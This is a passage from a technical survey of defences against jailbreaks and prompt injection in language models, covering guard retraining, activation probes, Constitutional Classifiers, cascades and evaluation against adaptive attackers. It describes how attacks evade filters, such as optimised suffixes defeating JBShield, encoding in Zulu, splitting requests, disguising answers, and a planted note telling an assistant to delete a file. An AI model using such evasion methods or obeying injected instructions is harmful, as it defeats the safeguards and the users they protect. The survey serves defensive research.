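An attack is a new variant if the filter's training data already cover the method that produced it, and otherwise it belongs to a new family. The boundary depends on the filter. Morse code and a Caesar cipher have almost nothing in common for a filter that compares characters, but a filter that decodes messages first can treat them as one family. A defender can test whether a new attack is a variant or a new family by training the filter on every attack caught so far and checking how often it misses the new one.

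All the unseen attacks in RapidResponseBench were modifications of strategies the defender had observed, so the 15-fold reduction is weak evidence of how well the defence would block new families.

Real jailbreaks seem to have included many more new variants than new families, at least in 2023. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dating from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues sampled these prompts according to their popularity over time and paired each sample with a different harmful request.

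A guard trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and only 5.5% nine months later, even though the website had added a new prompt about every four days. Retraining the guard every week on its own labels lowered the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining on correct labels from people did no better.

Self-labelling works when each week's attacks resemble the previous week's closely enough for the guard to label them correctly. With a new family, it can make the guard worse, because the guard labels the attacks harmless and then trains on those mistakes. The results also come from prompts written by people who mostly weren't trying to evade this guard. Attackers who use language models to search for new strategies could change the mix of attacks considerably.

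### Noticing a new family

To find new families, Piet and colleagues take prompts that drew a harmful answer and test whether the jailbreak in each also works for other harmful requests. A language model separates the jailbreak from the original request and replaces that request with ten others, each about a different kind of harm. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak that works for many purposes. Like the emulator that detects shellcode decoders, this test depends on behaviour that the attacker can't easily give up.

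At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, while the weekly retrained guard missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. But the test found some attacks with optimised suffixes that the retrained guard had missed. Piet and colleagues suggest showing the test's findings to analysts instead of training on them automatically.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, look for prompts with an unusual form. Their guard is a small language model that turns each prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. They compute the average list $\mu_c$ for safe and for unsafe training prompts, and measure the new prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the nearer average:

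$$d(x)=\min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how ordinary prompts vary, so a difference adds more to the distance in a direction where they vary little. The system flags prompts that are further away than 99% of the training prompts. Each flagged prompt triggers a small update through LoRA, a method that trains a few added parameters and leaves the rest fixed.

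Yang and colleagues tested ten types of jailbreak. The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The guard then needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best detection rate on 50 other prompts of the same type. It adapted quickly to fixed templates and more slowly to requests in Base64 (a text encoding) or Zulu. When one guard learned all ten types in turn, it detected every test prompt by the end.

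The test had about as many jailbreaks as ordinary prompts, which is very unlike typical traffic. The published rates imply that the detector flagged roughly 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, about 97% of the flagged prompts would be ordinary. Yang and colleagues updated the guard only on jailbreaks that the detector had flagged correctly, so they didn't test what happens when the guard trains on false alarms. They checked that the guard still handled plain-language prompts well, but not whether it had started to block harmless messages in Zulu.

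### Storing examples instead of retraining

A defender can also skip the training and look up similar attacks. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that stores known jailbreak prompts, strategy summaries drawn from research papers, and harmful answers. A language model first compares an incoming prompt with the most similar stored prompts and, if the result is inconclusive, with the strategy summaries. If the prompt passes, the system compares the target's answer with the stored harmful answers. When it catches an attack only at this last stage, it adds the prompt to its known jailbreak prompts.

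The input check detected 3.3% of jailbreaks with empty stores and 80% after the system had processed about 90 attacks. Most of the improvement came from attacks with fixed templates, which needed only a few stored examples. Detection stayed much weaker for PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The prompt store is an approximate blacklist that compares meanings, and it has the usual trouble with varied attacks. When Chang and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, more prompts got past the prompt store, but overall detection didn't fall, presumably because the strategy summaries still applied.

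The feedback loop can learn only from attacks that the second stage catches. Among jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, the fully stocked system missed 13.7% at the input and caught only 15.9% of those at the output. About five in six of the missed attacks therefore never entered the store.

Looking things up also takes time and money. The input check took 6.8 seconds per prompt on average and the output check another 3.6, at a combined cost of about $0.009. The system wrongly blocked 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. But a new entry takes effect immediately, so this approach could be a useful stopgap while a guard is being retrained.

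### Training against an attacker that also improves

RapidResponseBench uses a fixed list of attacks, whereas *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improves an attacker and a guard together. The attacker starts with a pool of 50 strategies. It adds strategies from public sources, mutates and combines existing ones, and revises those that fail. A new strategy enters the pool only if it differs enough from the others and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a test model. In each round, the attacker disguises prompts to fool the current guard, and the guard trains on the results.

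The attacker disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, to keep the guard from learning to block a prompt for its form instead of its purpose. Each round has 500 training examples, made up of 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones, and the plain version of each. The finished guard let through 80% of harmless requests that sound suspicious. A guard trained without disguising the harmless prompts let through 59%, and one trained without any harmless prompts let through only 25%.

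After 20 rounds, the guard detected an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.0% for the best existing guard in the test. Training on the same number of examples from a fixed set that the strongest attacker had produced in advance gave 89.6%, so some of the gain came from attacks aimed at the guard's current weaknesses.

Qi and colleagues also saved copies of the attacker and the guard at several stages of training. Given up to 60 tries per request, the attacker with 150 strategies beat the guard from the 50-strategy stage on 84% of requests. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, so training on new attacks hadn't weakened the guard against old ones.

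To test the guard on new families, they kept some attack families out of the whole process, grouping attacks by how they work rather than by their wording. The guard from the 50-strategy stage let through 54% of prompts from these families, and the one from the 200-strategy stage let through 26%. A guard whose attacker had stayed at 50 strategies still let through 49%. Learning about many families evidently helped the guard block others, but about a quarter of the attacks still got through, even though they weren't adapted to the guard. If four different prompts each had an independent 26% chance of getting through, at least one would do so 70% of the time.

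An attacker may have fewer families than the number of strategies suggests. Qi and colleagues calculate that 200 strategies in sequences of three give about 8 million possibilities. Most of these recombine the same strategies, and a guard that recognises one strategy may catch every sequence that contains it.

### A guard that updates in production

Since April 2026, the Chinese company Sangfor has used an automated system called SESG to update the guard model it sells to other businesses. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. SESG responds to new jailbreak techniques, which put familiar harm into an unfamiliar form, and to new harm categories, which concern subjects the guard never trained on, such as advice on betting, and may take an ordinary form.

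Sangfor's security team finds new techniques manually, collecting them from customers, internal tests, research papers and online forums, then writes a description and supplies at least 30 examples. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection of new techniques too unreliable because the techniques vary so much.

New harm categories come mainly from customers' reports, but SESG also searches the traffic for them. It computes an embedding $\phi(x)$ for each conversation $x$ and finds the $k=10$ nearest conversations in the guard's training data $D$. The novelty score is the average cosine distance to them:

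$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in \text{NN}_k(x;\,D)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big).$$

The score is 0.1 if the ten nearest training examples all have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the conversation, and 0.5 if they all have a similarity of 0.5. SESG also scores each training example against the rest of the training data, and keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It recalculates this threshold after each update, so a category the guard has learned no longer counts as new.

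A threshold that 1% of familiar examples exceed would produce far too many alarms by itself. It could select about 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary conversations a day. SESG therefore groups the selected conversations by similarity and sends a group to the security team only when it has at least 30 members. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. An attacker can avoid this check by staying below 30 conversations or by varying their content so much that they don't form a group.

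Once the team confirms a threat, SESG generates about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new technique, a language model infers rewriting rules from the examples and applies them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. Harmless requests in the same form train the guard not to block a request for its form alone. For a new harm category, the harmless examples share the harmful ones' subject. For example, a request for a betting strategy might appear alongside a harmless question about how banks detect illegal payments. Other checks then look for wrong labels and gaps in coverage.

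### Rebalancing the training data

SESG next runs the current guard eight times on every example. An example counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong in any run, or if the guard's average confidence is 0.8 or less. The hard examples tend to have the same label, because a guard facing a new threat usually either misses most of the harmful prompts or blocks most of the harmless ones.

SESG keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. For each label $y$, with $H_y$ hard and $E_y$ easy examples, the number of easy ones it keeps is

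$$\min(\rho_y H_y,\;E_y),$$

where $\rho_y$ is 0.5 for the label that the guard handles better and 0.25 for the other. In the gambling round, the published totals imply about 1,520 hard examples among the harmful prompts and 560 among the harmless ones. SESG added 380 easy harmful examples and 280 easy harmless ones, for a training set of 2,740. The ratio of harmful to harmless examples fell from 2.7 to about 2.3.

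Training on the hard examples alone gave an F1 score (the F-measure used earlier, here out of 100) of 90.1 on gambling. Swapping the two rates gave 94.0, and the chosen rates gave 98.6. Using all 4,000 examples gave 97.3, and in a second test on role play, the full and reduced sets scored the same. The main benefit of rebalancing over using the full set is therefore that the model trains on less data. This reduction accumulates over rounds, because SESG retrains from the base model on the examples from every round so far.

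SESG deploys the new guard if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and hasn't dropped by more than five points on any earlier one. If the guard scores below 90 on the new threat, SESG generates new data. If it scores between 90 and 95, SESG adds a stage of reinforcement learning. After two failures, people take over.

### What the production record adds

Ming and colleagues followed six threats in the order the guard learned them. The third column of the table gives the F1 score just before the guard trained on each threat, when it had already trained on all the threats in the rows above.

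| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | After all six rounds | Best static guard | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.1 | 27.1 | 18.8 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 88.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.2 | 84.2 | 86.4 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 97.9 | 86.6 | 94.5 |
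| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 78.4 | 92.5 |

Training on five other threats raised the score on mathematical notation by only 11 points, and training on the threat itself raised it by another 28. Most other rows show a similar pattern. Families vary in how much they have in common, but a guard seems to need examples of a new family to detect it reliably. DARWIN's guard improved more on unfamiliar families, perhaps because it trained on many more strategies.

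The comparison with static guards gives SESG an advantage. Ming and colleagues selected threats that their original guard had handled badly, trained it on them, and compared the result with eight guards that had not been trained on them. Some of those guards may also follow different rules. Many developers wouldn't ask a guard to block a false statement about which country a city belongs to, so a low score on such statements isn't necessarily a failure. AdaptiveGuard's novelty detector never responded to the territorial claims or the dangerous advice, because both look like ordinary text.

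As a check, Ming and colleagues reproduced three published attacks. The final guard caught 89%, 94% and 86% of the prompts from these attacks, with F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. The test sets contain only harmful prompts, so false positives couldn't lower the F1 scores. The guard's scores on six general safety benchmarks stayed roughly level throughout the updates.

From April to June 2026, 15 new threats required an update, and SESG completed 14 of the updates. It couldn't complete the other, for an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples were too weak in that language.

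### Response time and the arrival of new families

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. Doing the same by hand took Sangfor 40 to 90 hours per threat. Both figures start from when the team begins to confirm and describe the threat, so they exclude the time attackers had already been using it, which Ming and colleagues don't report.

If new families arrive at an average rate $\lambda$ and each stays usable for an average time $R$, the average number open to attackers at any moment is

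$$N=\lambda R.$$

Fifteen threats in two months is about one every four days. If each stayed open for only the 20 hours of a typical round, $N$ would be about 0.2. If it also took two weeks to notice each one, $N$ would be about 3.7. Going back to a 65-hour manual process would then raise $N$ only to about 4.2, so faster detection would help much more than faster training.

The team's limited capacity is a stronger argument for automation. Sangfor's team could handle at most three or four threats a month by hand, but seven or eight were arriving. The backlog would have grown by about four a month, and new threats would have waited longer and longer.

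An attacker can, however, produce thousands of new variants during a single round of training. A defender can't keep up by collecting them one at a time, so the guard has to block most of them in advance. The 15-fold reduction in attack success on RapidResponseBench after one example per strategy is encouraging, although an attacker who can test prompts against the new guard would probably find the ones that still work.

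Automatic updates also give attackers a way to influence the guard. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that better detection in systems like DARWIN does not establish whether the evidence behind each update is safe to train on. An attacker could send many harmless messages in an unusual style together with a few harmful ones, so that the guard learns to block the style. Partly for this reason, Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm every threat, and they accept the extra delay.

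## Detecting what all the variants share

A filter can stop attacks no matter how much they vary if it blocks every input with a trait that an attack must have to succeed. If the trait is only common among attacks, attackers can drop it and still succeed.

If all the inputs that achieve an attacker's goal share a trait, a filter can stop them all by blocking everything with that trait, however many variants the attacker can produce. The trait also has to be rare among legitimate inputs, or the filter will block too many of them. Vulnerability signatures meet both conditions, because an attack has to trigger the flaw and ordinary requests hardly ever do. Perplexity filters don't meet the first condition, because a jailbreak can be written in ordinary prose.

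A trait can appear in every known attack without being essential, like the nine bytes that all of CLET's decoders contained. To find out whether attacks need a trait, a defender has to try to build an attack that works without it.

A jailbreak succeeds only if the target model understands a harmful request and answers it instead of refusing, which may leave traces in the model's internal calculations. The answer must also be useful, and a classifier may be able to recognise such an answer in the text. Defenders have built filters based on both ideas.

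### Reading a model's activations

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. An activation-based detector examines these numbers instead of the text. It requires little extra computation, because the model calculates the activations anyway. Researchers hope that prompts with the same purpose produce similar activations even if they share no wording.

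The simplest such detector is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the prompt if the sum exceeds a threshold. In effect, it measures how far the activations point in one particular direction. A natural choice at layer $l$ is the refusal direction,

$$r_l=\mu_l^{\text{harmful}}-\mu_l^{\text{harmless}},$$

the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, describe earlier work by Arditi and colleagues on 13 chat models. Removing this component from the activations stopped the models refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Some optimised suffixes work by weakening the same component. If every jailbreak had to do this, a detector could look for it whatever the wording.

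*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) describes a test for whether two types of jailbreak work alike. The test measures the average change each type makes to the model's activations, then subtracts one type's change while the model answers a jailbreak of the other type. If the jailbreak fails more often, the two types probably share a mechanism. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a comparable experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads both images and text. A jailbreak direction estimated from any of three datasets gave nearly the same protection on all of them, with attack success rates within 1.7 percentage points. But the comparison covered only one model and one way of building the images.

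Jailbreaks that work on more than one model also provide indirect evidence. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the 10,329 prompts from 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts. For highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts made the two more similar, and jailbreaks then transferred better. Jailbreaks therefore seem to exploit something about how models represent prompts, though different jailbreaks could exploit different things.

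Other studies suggest that probes often learn an incidental signal. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a probe with an AUROC of 0.933, which means that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 93.3% of the time. The probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. A second probe, which read an earlier layer, was largely detecting the topic. It separated two harmless collections better (AUROC 0.866) than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643).

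*Before the Last Token* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The probes it studied caught jailbreaks whose activations still resembled those of plain harmful requests, and missed those whose activations did not. A probe trained on plain harmful requests can therefore be accurate on them and still miss jailbreaks that a filter is meant to catch. Better designs help, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that no design was best for every kind of change in the data, and all of them let through more than 1% of adversarial attacks.

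### Two detectors from 2026

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) trained a separate classifier for each layer of a model. Their system skips any layer whose classifier gives a prompt a jailbreak probability above 70%. They tested it on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't affect the result. It stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted the answers to 6 of 100 harmless prompts. With samples this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 85% for jailbreaks and from 3% to 12% for harmless prompts.

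The test jailbreaks came from the same public collection as the training ones. Most were instructions to the model to adopt a persona or ignore its rules, and none were generated by an optimisation program. The 78% is therefore evidence only about prompts similar to the training ones. Even so, most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through were persona prompts, which tend to repeat their instructions throughout the text.

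In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) try to separate a prompt's goal (what is requested) from its framing (how the request is presented). They built a collection of 6,269 prompts by having GPT-4.1 vary one while keeping the other fixed. They then trained a small network on pairs of these prompts to split a model's activations into a goal part and a framing part. Their detector, FrameShield, flags a new prompt if its framing part differs too much from those of about 1,200 harmless examples.

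The better of FrameShield's two versions classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly on eight models. JBShield, an earlier activation-based detector, scored 59% to 75% on the same prompts. FrameShield can recognise a familiar framing around a new request, which is useful against an attacker who reuses one template.

But an attacker can change a prompt's framing, as long as the goal stays the same. FrameShield works only if the detector can identify as unusual every framing that gets past the target model's refusals. The harmful prompts in the test were derived from a public set of jailbreaks that weren't designed to evade FrameShield, so the results can't settle whether it can.

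### How an attack evaded JBShield

JBShield computes two scores from a model's activations on a prompt, one for how closely the prompt resembles harmful requests and one for how closely it resembles known jailbreaks. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

Requiring both signals before blocking a prompt keeps false positives low, but an attacker then has to suppress only one signal to evade the filter. If each signal alone flags 5% of harmless prompts, and the two are independent, both flag only 0.25% of them. Blocking a prompt when either signal fires would raise the rate to 9.75%.

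JBShield's developers reported that adaptive attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded. Derya and Sunar built a stronger adaptive attack that kept the harm score below its threshold, although the jailbreak score stayed above its own threshold for every prompt. Across five settings, the attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in the best setting. These rates exclude requests for which the attack failed to produce a candidate prompt. With those included, the best setting succeeded on 47 of 100 requests. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't stop the attack.

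The model answered these requests, so it must still have represented their meaning. The harm score was therefore measuring something that usually accompanies harmful requests but isn't needed to answer them.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It flags a prompt whose Mahalanobis distance is large from both the harmless average and the plainly harmful average, as AdaptiveGuard does, and it can be calibrated without examples of jailbreaks. The idea is that an attacker has to weaken refusal to get an answer, but doing so makes the 15 numbers differ from those of a harmless prompt.

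At a false-positive rate of 5%, the new detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had beaten JBShield, and at 1% it caught 133. Derya and Sunar also attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed about 13 times as many steps.

That 7% applies only to attacks that optimise a suffix. The detector caught 58% of 50 fluent prompts from PAIR and 72% of those from AutoDAN, which evolves readable templates. PAIR's prompts had activations close to those of harmless prompts, even though nobody was trying to evade the detector. An attacker facing it would probably start with fluent prompts. The experiments also used only one model.

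### Constitutional Classifiers

A filter can also look for the harmful information itself. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes such a system from Anthropic. One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's output as it is generated and can stop it at any token. Both are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

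The training data start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other models then translate and paraphrase these examples or wrap them in known jailbreaks, which is a form of proliferation. Automated red teaming adds new attacks, and contractors supply harmless text to keep false positives down. If a new danger emerges, the developer can change the list and generate new data.

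The classifiers should learn to recognise the restricted subject, because attackers can vary the wrappers around their requests as much as they like but still need an answer about that subject.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No report showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six. One report seemed to show a successful jailbreak, but it relied on a flaw in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

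The prototype also refused many legitimate requests. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, refused 0.38 percentage points more of ordinary traffic than an unguarded model and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreaks held out from its training, compared with 14% without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks were against the prototype, not the later version with the low refusal rate.

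### Universal jailbreaks

The prize was for a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues define as a strategy that reliably works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. They focus on these because, to make a weapon, someone without expertise would need detailed answers to many questions and couldn't check whether each was right.

A universal jailbreak lets the attacker pay for one search and reuse the result. Suppose instead that each strategy works on a random quarter of the questions. After $k$ strategies, the attacker can expect answers to a share

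$$1-(1-0.25)^k$$

of the questions, so reaching 95% takes 11 strategies. If each takes 30 hours to find, the attacker spends 330 hours instead of 30. Each new search also produces more flagged queries. Blocking reuse therefore makes the attacker pay for variety, even if each question still has some jailbreak that works.

This protection weakens when attackers share what they find. Others can copy a jailbreak until the developer blocks it, so only the first person has to spend time searching. The all-or-nothing standard also overlooks combinations, because two jailbreaks that each answer half of the questions could together answer them all.

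### Judging the output with its conversation

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two ways around the earlier design. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces, spread them through a long text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. The output classifier couldn't recognise these answers because it didn't see the instructions that explained the code.

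One solution is an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide the meaning of an answer in code, because the classifier also reads the explanation of the code that the model was given.

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cascade. A cheap first stage checks everything, and an expensive second stage checks only what the first finds suspicious. If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per exchange, and the first passes on a share $e$, the average cost is

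$$c_1+e\,c_2.$$

In the first cascade, $c_1$ was about a third of $c_2$ and $e$ was about 10%, so the average compute was about $0.43\,c_2$. The final system replaced the first stage with a linear probe on the protected model's activations, which takes almost no compute. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average compute fell to about $0.055\,c_2$, an eighth of the first cascade's.

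A cascade has the same weakness as JBShield, since an attack that evades the first stage never reaches the second. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage of their original cascade to pass on the vast majority of known attacks, which is acceptable because passing on a harmless exchange doesn't block it. For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final system combines the scores of the probe and the text classifier with nearly equal weights, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

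People tried to get each system to answer eight target questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the first.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
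| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks for the first system got answers to all eight questions, and took an average of 27 hours to find. Participants found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours. They found no universal jailbreak for either cascade, though they spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. But expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, using automated tools and substantial effort.

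The saving in compute is clear, but the ranking by robustness is much less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments between the second and third tests. The refusal rates are easier to trust because they come from real traffic. The final system refused 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000, and some of those may have been real attacks.

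### Disguised, divided and ambiguous content

Disguising an answer usually makes it worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output, on Claude Opus 4 with hard multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74% of the questions correctly without the attacks, 32% with one and 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the classifier and receive wrong instructions. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less, and stronger models will probably make fewer mistakes while using a code.

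An exchange classifier can connect the parts of a request only if they appear in the same conversation. Even then, the harmful purpose may emerge over several turns, and a filter that judges each message alone could miss it. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 students attack an Italian language model and collected 1,364 conversations, with about three adversarial prompts in each. If an attacker asks each part in a separate conversation, or from a different account, no single exchange contains the whole request. A defender would then have to link conversations, as stateful detectors link image queries, with the same risk of false positives.

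Some content is harmful only because of who uses it. A student and a would-be poisoner may request the same paragraph about a toxin, and a filter based only on the text must treat both requests the same way. The subject is essential to the attack but also common in legitimate requests, so filtering on it meets only one of the two conditions. A developer can instead block only more specific details, as Anthropic's constitution does, but must accept that some information useful to attackers gets through.

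Prompt injections can be even harder to recognise. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note telling an AI assistant that company policy requires it to delete a temporary file after changing a calendar entry. Nothing in the note is harmful by itself, and a filter that blocked every such instruction would also block ordinary office messages. The harm comes from the assistant obeying someone other than its user, and it may be impossible to tell from the wording who wrote the note.

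### Testing with attackers who adapt

Published tests have repeatedly made incidental traits of adversarial examples look essential. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 defences for image classifiers and found all of them much weaker than reported. By then, nearly all new defences were tested against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. But the developers of these 13 had often taken an attack that beat an earlier defence and reused it without redesigning it for the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy worked against all 13.

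Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in 12 defences for language models. The reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. One model trained on examples of prompt injections had failed against 2% of a fixed set of attacks but failed against 96% of adaptive ones. An automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four separate prompt injection filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

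Automated attacks are not enough to test a defence thoroughly. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants together succeeded in every case.

The automated search used a lot of computing power and could see the filters' confidence scores, which a real service would normally hide. The results therefore show that these filters can be beaten, but not how much effort an outsider would need. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. A developer who wants to measure that effort should also run a test with only the access an outsider would have, and record the hours and queries that each successful attack takes, as Anthropic's red-teaming programme did.

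### Holding out whole families

If a researcher splits a collection of jailbreaks at random, the training and test sets will contain variants of the same families. A filter can then score well by recognising templates it saw in training. To test whether the filter detects a trait that all the families share, the researcher has to keep whole families out of training, as DARWIN's developers did.

Giarrusso and colleagues offer a suitable set of seven attack families, grouped by how the attacks work rather than the harm they are meant to cause: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation (claiming special authority), cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. A developer could train a detector on six families, test it on the seventh and repeat for each family. Real attacks often combine techniques, so the training set should exclude every conversation that uses the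 held-out technique, even in combination with others. The developer should also set the threshold and choose which layers to read without using the held-out family.

### Fixing the false-positive rate

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four activation-based detectors on four models and 12 families of jailbreak. One of the detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. The researchers set its threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, which are messier than curated ones, the same threshold flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the model.

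Resetting the threshold using real prompts returned the false-positive rate to about 5%, but reduced MTK's average detection rate on Llama-2 from 97% to 57%. Testing on curated prompts alone would have greatly overstated the detector's performance. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, none of the four detectors caught more than an average of 42% of attacks on any model.

AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would block half of all harmless prompts. Suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, yet a filter allowed to block only 5% of harmless prompts catches no attacks. MTK came close to this on Llama-3 against SAA, a family of attacks that adds an optimised suffix to a template. MTK's AUROC was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks.

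### Reporting each family and each number of tries

The table shows MTK's detection rates for five of the 12 families at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The Zulu attack translates the request into Zulu, and DrAttack breaks it into parts.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| Zulu | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| AutoDAN | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
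| DrAttack | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| PAIR | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| Average of all 12 | 57% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

MTK almost always misses at least one family on every model, but not the same family on each. The original SAA prompts all contained the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues repeated the test with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 97% of these prompts without the suffix and 0.7% with it. The request and template were the same in both cases, so the suffix hid whatever MTK had been detecting. A simple perplexity filter caught every original SAA prompt on three of the four models but did poorly on fluent families, so the two kinds of filter could complement each other.

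Updating a detector to catch one family can also make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with ones resembling SAA. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the average for the other families fell from 47% to about 10%, and detection of SAA fell too. Developers therefore need to retest every family after each update.

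The average over families would describe the risk if attackers chose a family at random, but they can try several and keep the one that works. If $t_i$ is the detection rate for family $i$, and the attacker sends one prompt from each of $n$ families, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}t_i,$$

assuming the results are independent. For MTK on Llama-3, this is more than 99.9% with all 12 families. Without SAA it is still about 93%, even though the filter catches 81% of the attacks in the remaining 11 families on average.

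Getting past the filter doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, because the target model may still refuse. The most useful test would therefore count harmful answers from the whole system after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, for each family and at a stated false-positive rate. The results should also show whether the service would have suspended the account before the attacker made that many tries.
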